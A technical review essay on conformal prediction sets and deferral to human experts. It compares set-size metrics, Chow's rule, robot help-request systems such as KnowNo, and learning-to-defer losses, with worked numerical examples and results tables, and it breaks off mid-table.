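The image experiments by Min and colleagues depend on badly damaged classifiers. They added a large constant to the logits of several classes in pretrained ImageNet networks, and the RAPS sets then held about 300 labels each. With ResNet-152 and p = 0.95, the trick reduced the average from 301.53 to 288.98 labels. Emptying 5% of the sets lowered the average by about 15 labels, while each remaining set grew by fewer than three. Such sets are too large to be useful with or without the trick. For numerical predictions, they also added errors on purpose, and the trick shortened the average interval on nine of ten real datasets.

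Other metrics don't reliably reveal the trick. On the ImageNet data, Min and colleagues computed the ten criteria from Vovk and colleagues, and the trick improved seven of them, including average excess. Forbidding empty sets doesn't help either, because a variant that returned very small non-empty intervals instead still produced shorter intervals than the original method on all ten datasets.

Coverage by group can even improve. The random draw doesn't depend on the input, so it affects every group equally, while the stricter level can help groups that had low coverage. For one group in a survey of medical spending, coverage rose from 75.5% to 81.8%. Size-stratified coverage should be better at detecting the trick, because the empty sets never contain the true label and the other sets have coverage above the target.

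### Measuring stability

Min and colleagues propose a further metric called interval stability. It requires running a method many times on the same input with the same calibration data, computing the variance of the set size, and averaging over inputs. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. A deterministic method scores zero. The Prejudicial Trick scores

p × (1 − p) × average squared size of its non-empty sets

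For Bob, this is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.7, and for Alice it is zero.

A high score doesn't prove that a method games coverage. Min and colleagues also measured localised conformal prediction, which widens or narrows each interval according to a trained estimate of how hard the input is. Retraining this estimate between runs changed the intervals, and the method scored higher than the trick on two of ten datasets. That variation may come from ordinary differences between training runs. The random component of APS would also produce a score above zero.

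An interval stability of zero doesn't prove that the sets are useful either. Bob could tell everyone born between January and March that they will recover immediately. If birth month is unrelated to recovery, his coverage and average length would stay about the same, and his interval stability would be zero. Interval stability therefore detects randomness, but not misses that occur on the same inputs every time. ERT could detect this version of the trick if birth month were among the inputs.

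A network trained with ConfTr always gives the same THR set for the same input, so it can't literally carry out the trick. It could only imitate the trick by using some irrelevant detail of the input in place of a coin toss, as Bob does with birth months. When the probabilities are inaccurate, this might reduce the average size, but so would better ranking. Min and colleagues describe ConfTr as one of several "principled and meaningful advances", not as an example of the trick. Their experiments add the trick by hand to existing conformal methods, so they show that it can improve the metric, but not that gradient descent would produce it.

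## Do smaller sets lead to better deferral?

Three numbers describe how well a deferral system works. The deferral rate d is the share of inputs that the system sends to a person. The action error e is the share of wrong answers among the inputs that the system handles alone. Joint accuracy is the share of all inputs that end with the right answer, whoever gave it:

joint accuracy = (1 − d) × (1 − e) + d × a

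Here a is the person's accuracy on the deferred inputs, which may be well below their usual accuracy because these inputs tend to be hard. If a system defers 20% of inputs and misclassifies 5% of the rest, and the person is right on 80% of the deferred ones, joint accuracy is 92%.

Average set size doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose 60 of every 100 inputs get a singleton and the other 40 get ten labels each. If a new training loss cuts each of the larger sets to five labels and leaves the singletons alone, the average falls from 4.6 to 2.6. The system still defers the same 40 inputs and gives the same 60 answers. Only *a* can change, because the person has a shorter list to choose from.

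### What coverage implies for singletons

Coverage does limit the action error of a system that acts only on singletons, though loosely. With two labels and no empty sets, every miss is a wrong singleton. With more labels, larger sets usually account for some of the misses, so the earlier formula becomes an upper limit:

error among singletons ≤ α / share of singletons

With α = 0.1 and 40% singletons, the limit is again 25%. A designer can't simply pick the α that gives a desired limit, because lowering α also makes singletons rarer.

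*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two ways a binary classifier can reach 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of inputs get a correct singleton, 10% get a wrong one and 10% get both labels. In the second, 90% get both labels and 10% get a wrong singleton. The action error, which is the share of singletons that are wrong, is 11% in the first case and 100% in the second.

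In practice, singletons usually do better than that. When Mehrtens and colleagues built APS sets for images of skin lesions, the singletons contained the true label more often than the target required. They attribute this to the network's confidence scores, not to the conformal procedure, which doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular set size. In the same test, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma.

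They recommend selective classification instead, which accepts the top label when its probability exceeds a cut-off. The procedure uses calibration data to choose a cut-off that, with high probability, keeps accuracy among the accepted answers above a chosen level. This controls the action error directly, but it can require a lot of data because few examples pass a high cut-off.

### Deferral in the ten-label example

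In the ten-label example, 90% of inputs are easy. The top label is right on 99% of the easy inputs and 19% of the hard ones. The table shows the results of using the smallest sets for each target. The last column assumes a person gets 90% of the hard inputs right.

| Coverage target | Average size | Deferral rate | Action error | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, system defers empty sets | 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 98.1% |
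| 85%, system uses the top label instead | 0.9 | 0% | 9% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0% | 9% | 91.0% |
| 95% | 1.9 | 10% | 1% | 98.1% |
| 90% on each kind of input | 1.8 | 10% | 1% | 98.1% |

The system defers exactly the hard inputs when the sets have conditional coverage (last row). When it uses the smallest sets that meet a 90% marginal coverage target, it defers nothing and gets 81% of the hard inputs wrong. Cutting the average set size from 1.8 to 1.0 makes deferral much worse.

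Cutting the average set size further, to 0.9, can make deferral good again. At the 85% target, the hard inputs get empty sets. If the system defers these inputs, it makes the same decisions as with an average size of 1.8 or 1.9. If it falls back on the top label, it makes the same mistakes as at the 90% target.

The joint accuracy of 98.1% requires a person who has information that isn't in the input. The probabilities in this example are the true ones, so nobody who sees only a hard input can name its label correctly more than 19% of the time. A doctor who can order another test might reach 90% on these inputs, but if the doctor sees only the same photograph, joint accuracy is at most 91% in every row.

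### The rule that defers least

If sets with two or more labels go to a person, an obvious goal is to have as few of them as possible. This is the multiple-set criterion of Vovk and colleagues. With true probabilities, one can work out which sets meet it best at a given marginal coverage. Let p₁ be the probability of an input's top label. There are three options for each input:

- An empty set adds no coverage. The top label alone would add p₁ without creating a multiple-label set, so an empty set is never better.
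- A singleton with the top label adds p₁ of coverage.
- Any set with two or more labels counts once, whatever its size. The best choice is therefore the full list of labels, which adds coverage of 1.

If every input starts with only its top label, which has probability p₁, then replacing one of these singletons with the full list of labels creates one multiple-label set and gains 1 − p₁ of coverage. Replacing the singletons with the lowest p₁ first therefore reaches the target coverage with the fewest replacements. This gives a cut-off c, where the set is the top label if p₁ is at least c and the full list otherwise.

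In deferral terms, the system answers when its top probability is high enough and defers the other cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the field of selective classification to this rule, known as Chow's rule. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* derives the same sets as a special case of its scoring method, using a classifier's estimated probabilities in place of the true ones.

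The full list never misses the true label, so every miss is a wrong answer that the system acted on. The coverage constraint therefore limits wrong actions to a share α of all inputs, and the limit on singleton error becomes an equation:

action error = α / (1 − deferral rate)

Minimizing expected loss gives the same rule. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a review adds a loss of r, and the reviewer errs at rate h, the system should defer when 1 − p₁ is greater than r + h. Raising r or h lowers the cut-off on p₁, so the system should act on answers it is less sure of.

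THR gives the smallest average sets, but when the top label reaches τ, whether the set is a singleton depends on the second-highest probability rather than the highest. Suppose τ is 0.15. One input has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, so its set has two labels and the system defers, although the top label would be right 80% of the time. Another has a top label at 0.50 and fifty others at 0.01 each, so its set is a singleton and the system acts on a label that is right half the time. Swapping the two decisions would keep the deferral rate the same and cut the chance of a wrong action from 50% to 20%.

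With two labels this conflict disappears, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. It also disappears when τ is above 0.5, because two labels can't both reach that threshold. Every set is then a singleton or empty, and deferring the empty sets is exactly Chow's rule. The 85% target in the ten-label example works this way. But every deferred input then counts as a miss in α, so α no longer measures wrong actions.

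Chow's rule also defers too little when the target is loose. In the ten-label example, the top label is correct on 91% of inputs, so at a 90% target the rule defers nothing. At 95% it defers about half of the hard inputs, and deferring all of them requires a target of 99.1%. A designer who wants 1% action error has to set that as the target, since α = 0.1 allows errors on one input in ten.

### Smaller averages with more deferral

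*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* compares three rules on real data at α = 0.05: THR, the pure singleton rule (Chow's rule with estimated probabilities), and SOCOP, a compromise between them. SOCOP minimises the share of sets with multiple labels plus λ times the average set size, so it approaches THR as λ grows. TissueMNIST contains microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes. MMLU contains four-option exam questions, answered here by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The last column is the limit from the singleton formula.

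| Data | Rule | Average size | Sets with two or more labels | Limit on singleton error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-152) | THR | 2.27 | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 37.0% | 7.9% |
| | Pure singleton | 249 | 24.9% | 6.7% |
| TissueMNIST | THR | 2.65 | 78.8% | 23.6% |
| | SOCOP | 2.85 | 63.8% | 13.8% |
| | Pure singleton | 4.93 | 56.2% | 11.4% |
| MMLU | THR | 2.43 | 67.5% | 15.4% |
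| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 58.7% | 12.1% |
| | Pure singleton | 2.63 | 54.4% | 11.0% |

On all three datasets, the rule with the smallest average set defers the most. On ImageNet, switching from THR to the pure singleton rule nearly halves deferral, while the average set grows about 110-fold. The extra labels matter little unless the person uses the set as a shortlist, because a set with all 1,000 labels simply defers the case to them. SOCOP is meant for people who do use the shortlist. On ImageNet, it removes about a fifth of the deferrals and adds only 0.2 labels per set.

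The comparison somewhat favors the singleton rules. All the rules miss 5% of true labels, but under the pure singleton rule every miss is a wrong action, while under THR some misses are in sets that go to a person anyway. THR's singleton error may therefore be well below its limit, but the experiments don't report it. Indirect evidence suggests that the larger THR sets miss often. When *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* grouped the ImageNet sets by size, coverage in the worst group was about 20 points off the 95% target, which must mean about 75%, since coverage can't exceed 100%. That group can't have been the singletons, because they make up more than half of the sets and would have pulled overall coverage below 90%. So at least one group of larger sets gave the person a list without the true label about a quarter of the time.

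### Robots that ask for help

Some of the clearest deferral experiments come from robotics. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that follow plain-language instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. KnowNo uses these probabilities to build a THR set. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the set doesn't contain it.

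In this design, coverage controls joint accuracy. If the person always recognises the right option and the robot carries out steps reliably, a task can fail only when the prediction set omits that option, so the success rate is at least 1 − α. The guarantee does not cover action errors or the number of requests for help.

Ren and colleagues define minimal help as the smallest average number of options shown to the person, which is not the same as the fewest interruptions. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the sets averaged 2.22 options with one version of the language model PaLM 2 and 1.86 with an instruction-tuned version, but the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with both. The instruction-tuned model mainly reduced the number of sets with three or four options. If no sets were empty, the average size of the sets with more than one option fell from about 2.8 to 2.3.

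In other comparisons, smaller sets did come with fewer requests for help. On a real robot that sorted toy food, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, and its sets averaged 1.72 options. A simpler method without calibration, tuned to the same planning success, asked at 72% of steps and averaged 2.04 options. Average set size and the help rate are related, but reducing one doesn't guarantee reducing the other. Ren and colleagues suggest maximising the number of singletons as future work.

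Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, control the help rate separately. The user sets two limits, one for the rate at which sets miss the best action and one for the rate at which they contain more than one action. The method then works as follows:

1. List combinations of a threshold and a softmax temperature, which changes how confidence on one input compares with confidence on another.
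2. For each combination, measure both rates on 400 calibration scenarios.
3. Keep the combinations for which a statistical test shows that both rates are within their limits.

If no combination remains, the user learns that the two limits are incompatible for this predictor. KnowNo has no equivalent check, because with a fixed model the miss rate determines the threshold, which in turn determines the help rate.

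In a simulation where a robot car had to guess which of five hallways a human driver would take, the method succeeded in 86% of trials and asked for help in 27%, while KnowNo succeeded in 87% and asked for help in 58%. The help rate fell less on real robots, from 98% to 87% in one sorting task and from 93% to 85% in another. These reductions came without retraining the predictor, so rescaling the scores and choosing the threshold for the right target can already reduce deferral a lot.

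A better predictor also reduced how often help was needed. Lidard and colleagues repeated the hallway task with three predictors that succeeded 59%, 68% and 100% of the time without help. With help available, the help rate fell from 27% to 4% to zero, and success was always at least 86%. If conformal training improves how well a network ranks labels, it might reduce deferral in the same way, but so would any other improvement to the network.

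The robots also ask only when the uncertainty affects what they do. If two of the person's possible intentions lead to the same bin, the method merges them before counting the options. If the set is empty, the robot stops and the task counts as failed, whereas the system of Bary and colleagues would send the case to an expert. Two systems with the same average set size can therefore have quite different outcomes.

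### Deferring first, and choosing whom to ask

Deferral can also affect set size. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reverses the usual order by deferring first. It trains a classifier with an extra "defer" output, removes from the calibration data the inputs that the classifier would defer, and calibrates τ on the rest. Coverage then holds among the inputs that the system keeps. Because this shrinks the calibration sample, a system that defers 20% of inputs needs about 25% more calibration examples for equally stable coverage.

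Deferring the hardest inputs removes the lowest true-label scores, which raises τ and shrinks the remaining sets. On CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, THR sets averaged 3.26 labels without deferral and 2.07 when the system deferred 20% of inputs. System accuracy rose from 65.2% to 72.3% with a simulated expert who was right 70% of the time. Here better deferral led to smaller sets, which can also explain why small sets and good joint accuracy occur together.

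In systems with several experts, the labels in a set can matter even when it isn't a singleton. Bary and colleagues use these labels to choose the expert, so cutting a set from ten labels to five can change who gets the case. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, similarly use sets to decide which experts should vote on an image.

The table compares Bary and colleagues' method with the most accurate of four methods that learn when to defer, all using a ResNet-18. CIFAR-10H adds human labels to a standard image collection. HAM10000 contains images of skin lesions, and its experts are simulated. The last two columns give joint accuracy, followed by the deferral rate.

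| Data | Model alone | Best expert | Set-based deferral | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 91.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% (49%) | 99.6% (100%) |
| HAM10000 | 81.2% | 80.6% | 89.6% (39%) | 89.2% (15%) |

On HAM10000, the team was about eight points more accurate than either the model or the best expert alone. The learned method had nearly the same accuracy while deferring less than half as often. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the learned method's classifier, which was trained for 50 more epochs and was four to five points more accurate. On CIFAR-10H, the learned method sent every image to an expert, which is accurate but saves no work. The set-based method also needed far fewer expert labels than the learned method. On HAM10000, it used 840 per expert instead of 8,000.

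Bary and colleagues searched for the scoring rule and the value of α with the highest joint accuracy on held-out examples that the experts had labelled, rather than choosing α by set size. With APS, joint accuracy was highest at intermediate values of α, where the model and experts together outperformed both the model alone and the best expert. Shrinking the sets further lowered joint accuracy towards that of the model alone.

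### What people do with the cases they get

Joint accuracy also depends on a, and the evidence on a comes from trials with people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* tested three tasks: naming objects shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Participants answered every question themselves, even when the set contained only one label, so the trial measures how sets affect people's answers, not how well a deferral rule chooses cases.

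A follow-up on the emotion task used a less optimised scoring rule, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels. Participants' accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well on sets of a given size under both rules, so the drop came mainly from the less optimised rule producing fewer singletons. This supports the idea that singletons matter more than the average set size. However, the evidence is weak because the comparison wasn't preregistered and the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

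Two other results from the same trials count against deferral. First, the model alone was more accurate than people with conformal sets on the name task and on the emotion task, where it scored 67.2%. Deferring such cases to these people could lower joint accuracy, however well the system identifies the uncertain ones. Second, people who received no sets were less accurate on inputs for which the model produced larger sets. Deferring based on set size therefore gives people cases that they also find harder, so their accuracy over all inputs overstates their accuracy on the deferred ones.

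Babbar and colleagues ran a trial that comes closer to deferral. Sixty participants classified 15 images, either with conformal sets for all of them or with smaller sets for 12 and no set for the three that the system deferred. Accuracy was 67% in the first group and 76% in the second. But the experimenters picked the images to suit the comparison. They chose 12 for which deferral had shrunk the set and both sets contained the true label, and three for which the ordinary set did not contain it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* objects that images selected this way are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them.

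On the three deferred images, participants who saw a set containing only wrong labels chose one of those labels 93% of the time. A shortlist that lacks the true label can therefore be worse than no shortlist. This makes misses in larger sets harmful too, even though the system doesn't act on those sets. It also affects the comparison between THR and the pure singleton rule, which never gives the person an incomplete list.

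One safeguard is to ask the person first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the person proposes a set, and the model then removes unlikely labels and adds likely ones. Calibration limits how often the model removes a true label the person included and ensures that it recovers a chosen share of the true labels the person missed. The method produces one joint set for each input but does not address who should decide.

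### No direct test of conformal training

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no experiment that trained a classifier for smaller sets and then measured the deferral rate, the action error or joint accuracy. The systems above all use either ordinary classifiers or classifiers trained for deferral.

The published averages allow a rough calculation for Caltech-101, where DPSM gave about 90% of images a correct singleton and the rest an empty set. A system that deferred the empty sets would have a deferral rate of about 10% and an action error close to zero. A system that used the top label for those images instead would defer nothing and could be wrong on up to 10% of all images. The averages aren't enough to work out the share of singletons for the network trained with cross-entropy, so it's unclear how much more that network would have deferred, or how well Chow's rule would have worked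 on it.

Two recent methods address related problems. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) trains a network to jointly predict a number, give an interval and decide when to abstain, but leaves the version with prediction sets for future work. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) minimises the average size of prediction sets over the inputs that the system accepts, with separate requirements for how many it accepts and how often it errs on them. However, it adjusts only two thresholds and does not train the classifier.

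## What can be trained instead when sets decide who acts?

Average set size is a poor guide to when a system should defer. A designer who cares about deferral might instead train for more even coverage across inputs, so that hard inputs get larger sets and go to a person, or drop set size from the loss and train the choice between acting and deferring.

### Penalising size class by class

ConfTr penalises size with the same weight λ for every class. Class adaptive conformal training (CaCT), the method that Marani and colleagues propose, learns a separate weight for each class. Its loss is

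cross-entropy + the sum over classes k of [λ_k z_k + ½ρ_k z_k²]

Here z_k is the average soft size for inputs whose true class is k, minus a target of 1. The bracket applies when λ_k + ρ_k z_k is positive; otherwise the penalty is constant. After each pass through the training data, the method measures z_k on separate validation data and replaces λ_k with λ_k + ρ_k z_k, or with zero if that is negative. With ρ_k = 1, λ_k rises by 2 for a class whose sets average three labels and by 0.2 for a class whose sets average 1.2. If a class stays above the target without improving, the method also increases ρ_k by a fifth.

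The loss contains no estimate of coverage. It relies on the assumptions that classes with large sets are the neglected ones and that penalizing the size of those sets will make the network rank those classes' labels better. This reasoning would fail if the hard inputs in the ten-label example formed a class, because their single-label sets would already meet the hard size target, with 19% coverage.

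The assumption mostly held in experiments. CaCT produced smaller sets than cross-entropy in all 18 comparisons (nine datasets, with THR and APS), and the class coverage gap narrowed in 17 and stayed the same in one. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, with THR at α = 0.1, average set size fell from 8.30 labels with cross-entropy to 3.03 with CaCT, and the gap fell from 6.90 points to 4.53. But DPSM, which has no class weights, had already reached 4.21 labels and a gap of 4.91 points. On ordinary CIFAR-100, CaCT had smaller sets than DPSM (2.56 labels against 2.81) but less even coverage (a gap of 4.21 points against 3.69).

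Differences of a few tenths of a point may also be noise. The CIFAR-100 test split has about 50 images per class, so chance would produce an average gap of about 3.3 points on one split even if every class had a true coverage of 90%.

### Making the scores uniform

CUT, the baseline that did well in several earlier comparisons, targets coverage more directly. *Training Uncertainty-Aware Classifiers with Conformalized Deep Learning* (Einbinder, Romano and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that, if the classifier's probabilities are correct, the true label's randomised APS score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the input.

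If a network correctly reports probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three labels, the top label's score falls between 0.4 and 1, the second's between 0.1 and 0.4, and the third's between 0 and 0.1. The length of each range equals that label's chance of being true, so the true label's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an overconfident network instead reports 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for the same input, the true label is still one of the lower two 40% of the time. Its score is then below 0.02, so the scores cluster near zero.

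The loss measures this pile-up on one half of the training data and adds it to cross-entropy on the other half:

(1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × the largest value of |share of scores below w − w|, over all w from 0 to 1

The second term is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the scores and a uniform distribution. This distance is 0.38 in the overconfident case, because 40% of the scores lie below 0.02. Smooth sorting makes the distance differentiable.

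Einbinder and colleagues prove that scores are uniform for every input exactly when coverage is right for every input at every α. But each training input usually comes with one label, so the loss can only test whether scores pooled across many inputs are uniform, and pooling can hide errors. For example, if scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 for half of the inputs and between 0.5 and 1 for the other half, the pooled scores would be uniform and the penalty would be zero. At a 90% target, however, coverage would be 80% in the first half and 100% in the second. Only the cross-entropy term discourages such errors.

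The main image experiment used CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the images partly erased, which made them very hard to recognise. One of the baselines was a "hybrid" loss designed to produce small sets, similar to conformal training. The table gives APS results at a 90% target for networks trained on 45,000 images, stopping at the best validation accuracy. The last column weights intact and erased images four to one.

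| Loss | Coverage, intact | Coverage, erased | Size, intact | Size, erased | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92% | 81% | 1.50 | 5.05 | 2.21 |
| Hybrid (small sets) | 91% | 86% | 1.38 | 5.30 | 2.16 |
| Uniform scores | 90% | 87% | 1.41 | 6.09 | 2.35 |

The uniform-score loss raised coverage on the erased images by six percentage points, with sets about 6% larger on average. The hybrid loss, which trains for small sets, did nearly as well on coverage and had the smallest average set size, which suggests that training for size need not sacrifice hard inputs. But it was less robust to overfitting. When training ran to the end and the networks overfitted, the hybrid loss gave 81% coverage on erased images and sets averaging about 5.6 labels, compared with 90% and 2.3 labels for the uniform-score loss.

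The drawback was clearer on data about credit card defaults, where 22% of customers defaulted and the target coverage was 80%. Einbinder and colleagues computed the penalty separately for each class. Compared with cross-entropy, this raised coverage of defaulters from 51% to 60%, but it also raised the average set size from 1.25 to 1.34 labels and the error rate of the top label from 26% to 33%. With only two labels and no empty sets, those averages would mean that deferral rose from 25% of customers to 34%. Coverage of defaulters was still 20 points below the target, which a separate threshold for each class would have met without retraining.

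### Even coverage from worse predictions

Gao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting Regression Models for Conditional Uncertainty Calibration*, use the same distance for models that predict a number, but try to measure it input by input. In the simplest version, every prediction gets an interval of the same width, set by the errors on all the calibration data. Coverage at an input x is then the share of possible outcomes at x whose errors fit inside that width. If errors at x have the same distribution as errors overall, coverage at x is on target. The largest shortfall or excess at x, over all choices of α, is exactly the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions. The loss is therefore

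mean squared error + λ × the largest such distance over all inputs

Nobody observes the full distribution of outcomes for a single input x, so the method fits a second model to generate plausible outcomes for each input and uses those samples instead. The true distance is at most the measured distance plus twice the generative model's error.

In the first simulation, outcomes average 0 for one group, which makes up 5% of inputs, and 2 for the rest. The model must be a straight line. With ordinary training, the line did not fit the group, and the intervals covered 55% of its outcomes against a 90% target. The new loss raised this coverage to 87%, but it also increased the average interval width from 3.62 to 4.59 and the mean squared error from 1.17 to 2.11.

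Judging by these numbers, the model learned something close to a flat line at 1, which is equally wrong for both groups. Such a line would have a squared error of 2 and 90% intervals about 4.6 wide, almost exactly the reported values. The loss evened out coverage by making predictions worse for the other 95% of inputs.

Results on real data were mixed. On recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, coverage in the worst slice of inputs rose from 75% to 83%, but the intervals became seven times as wide. On three datasets of medical spending, the same version of the method improved worst-slice coverage by three to seven percentage points and made the intervals about a tenth narrower.

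A classifier can also achieve perfectly even coverage by scoring labels at random, but its sets are then equally large on easy and hard inputs. These sets are useless for deferral because nearly every input would go to a person. Even coverage helps only if the classifier still distinguishes between inputs.

### Estimating coverage with a second model

Chenreddy and Delage (2024), in *End-to-end Conditional Robust Optimization*, train sets together with the decision that depends on them. A network looks at the current context, such as trading volumes, and outputs an ellipsoid of plausible stock returns. An optimiser then picks the portfolio whose worst case inside the ellipsoid is least bad. The training loss combines two terms:

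γ × cost of the resulting decisions + (1 − γ) × average of (estimated coverage − target)²

A second network estimates coverage by predicting from the context whether the ellipsoid will contain the actual returns. ERT, the diagnostic from Braun and colleagues, uses the same idea, but here the gradient also passes through the fitting of the second network. The estimate can distinguish between contexts only as well as that network can. If the network could output only a constant, the term would measure marginal coverage. Because the term averages over inputs, a small group with poor coverage has little effect on it, whereas the loss of Gao and colleagues depends mainly on the worst input.

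In a simulation with a 90% coverage target, three methods that built the sets first and optimised afterwards had average losses of 1.58 to 1.69 in the worst tenth of outcomes. Training only to reduce this loss lowered it to 1.03, but the ellipsoids contained the true returns only 23% of the time. Training for coverage as well gave a loss of 1.08 and coverage of 92%. The difference between the two losses was within the margin of error. Chenreddy and Delage don't report the size of the ellipsoids, so the effect of the coverage term on size is unknown.

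The 23% is the more instructive number because it means the sets that led to the lowest-cost decisions were terrible by the standards of conformal prediction. They only had to steer one particular optimiser, which they could do without containing the true outcome. Chenreddy and Delage defend the coverage term mainly by arguing that a person may refuse to follow a decision if the set behind it is usually wrong.

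### If exact conditional coverage is impossible, why train for it?

No useful procedure can guarantee coverage at every input for every possible distribution, so one might object to losses that aim for it. All of these teams except Marani's address this point. Einbinder and colleagues compromise: recalibration guarantees marginal coverage, and training improves coverage at individual inputs as far as it can. Gao and colleagues prove that coverage at every input approaches the target, to within the remaining penalty, but they assume that a generative model converges to the true distribution. The impossibility result implies that some assumption of this kind is needed. Chenreddy and Delage note that weaker guarantees exist, but that their effect on the decisions is unclear.

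The compromise seems sound to me for training, since a loss can still help on a given dataset despite a theorem about guarantees.

It is weaker as an answer for deployment, because nobody can certify adequate coverage for a rare kind of input without test data for it. However, deferral only requires correctly separating the inputs to act on from those to defer, which is less demanding than 90% coverage at each input.

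### Training the decision to defer

Learning to defer includes the choice between model and expert in the loss. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) count an error whenever the model acts and is wrong, or defers and the expert is wrong. The average loss is 1 minus the joint accuracy of the model and expert. The best rule is to defer when a(x), the expert's probability of being right on input x, is at least the probability of the top label. Chow's rule is the special case in which a(x) is constant.

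Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so training needs a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra class. The network's outputs q_1 to q_K and q_defer add up to 1, and the loss for one example is

−log q_y − log q_defer, if the expert was right
−log q_y, if the expert was wrong

For a given input, the expected loss is −Σ p_k log q_k − a(x) log q_defer. Its minimum is at

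q_k = p_k / (1 + a(x)) and q_defer = a(x) / (1 + a(x))

All the outputs share a denominator, so the largest output belongs to the best action. On a hard input in the ten-label example, the top label has probability 0.19 and the person is right 90% of the time. The best outputs are 0.10 for the top label and 0.47 for deferral, so the model defers. On an easy input, where the person is right 95% of the time, the best outputs are 0.51 for the top label and 0.49 for deferral, so the model acts. Joint accuracy is 98.1%.

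### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the real loss. The calculation above proves this for the loss of Mozannar and Sontag. Some results also say how fast the real loss improves. For a newer loss, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, prove that

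lost joint accuracy ≤ √2 × √(surrogate loss − its minimum)

provided each expert's term has a weight of at least 1. If training gets within 0.0002 of the minimum, the system loses at most two points of joint accuracy.

A smoothed set size has no such link to the decision. In the ten-label example, the soft size loss favoured an overconfident network, and even the smallest hard sets at 90% coverage gave a system that never deferred. The loss also doesn't use the expert's answers, so training produces the same model whether the expert is right on 90% of the hard inputs or 10%.

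Consistency guarantees assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 problems with two groups of inputs. A linear model couldn't fit both groups, and the expert was strong on one. Their consistent loss did no better than training a classifier and a model of the expert separately. A variant that stopped fitting labels the expert got right was 6.4 points more accurate, although it isn't consistent.

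A different property, realizable consistency, covers such cases. A surrogate has this property if minimising it within the chosen model class finds an error-free solution whenever some model in that class makes no errors together with the expert. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes such a surrogate but leaves open whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) seeks losses with both properties, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends this search to several experts.

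Accuracy gains can also come from deferring more. With simulated human annotators on CIFAR-10 images, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached a joint accuracy of 96.3%, against 95.1% for separately trained confidence estimates, but it deferred 48% of the images rather than 21%. The annotators alone were right 95.2% of the time. The loss included no penalty for using the annotators' time, so training did not discourage deferral on that basis.

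### Several experts

The extra-class design extends to several experts by adding one output for each. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) derives a general family of losses for this setting. A model that minimizes one of these losses ranks the actions correctly, but training can go badly before it reaches the minimum.

Montreuil and colleagues trace the problem to the shared outputs. Each correct expert adds another logarithm to the loss, and all outputs must add up to 1. If 24 experts are certain to be right on an input, the best output for a label that is certain to be true is only 1/25, even if the experts all give the same answer.

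On CIFAR-10 with simulated, largely redundant experts, joint accuracy under the extra-class loss fell from 81.5% with eight experts to 71.2% with 32. Although the loss is consistent, it did far worse than a classifier that never deferred, which was right about 91% of the time. Rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert avoids the pile-up but lowers the scores of all other correct experts. In one simulation, the system never chose a rare specialist on inputs where another expert was also right.

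Their remedy is to estimate the class probabilities separately from each expert's probability of being right. The network learns the class probabilities with cross-entropy and each expert's probability as a yes-or-no prediction. The system defers to the expert most likely to be right if that expert's probability exceeds the top label's. In the same test, joint accuracy was 91.8% to 91.9% for every number of experts tried.

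This largely returns to the approach that Mozannar and Sontag argued against, in which the classifier doesn't adapt to the expert's strengths. The two results are compatible because specialising helps when the model is too weak to fit everything, as in the linear simulation. With neural networks on clothing images, Montreuil and colleagues found that training the classifier and the expert estimates in separate stages changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with training them together in separate networks. For a capable classifier, the best available training for deferral may be plain cross-entropy plus a good estimate of when the expert is right.

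### Training on the cost of the action

Errors are rarely all equally serious. Mozannar and Sontag also give a consistent surrogate for arbitrary losses. For each example, it weights each action's −log q by the largest loss among the actions minus that action's own loss.

Suppose a skin lesion has a 10% chance of being melanoma. The loss is 20 for a missed melanoma, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a referral.

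| Action | Cost if benign | Cost if melanoma | Expected cost | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
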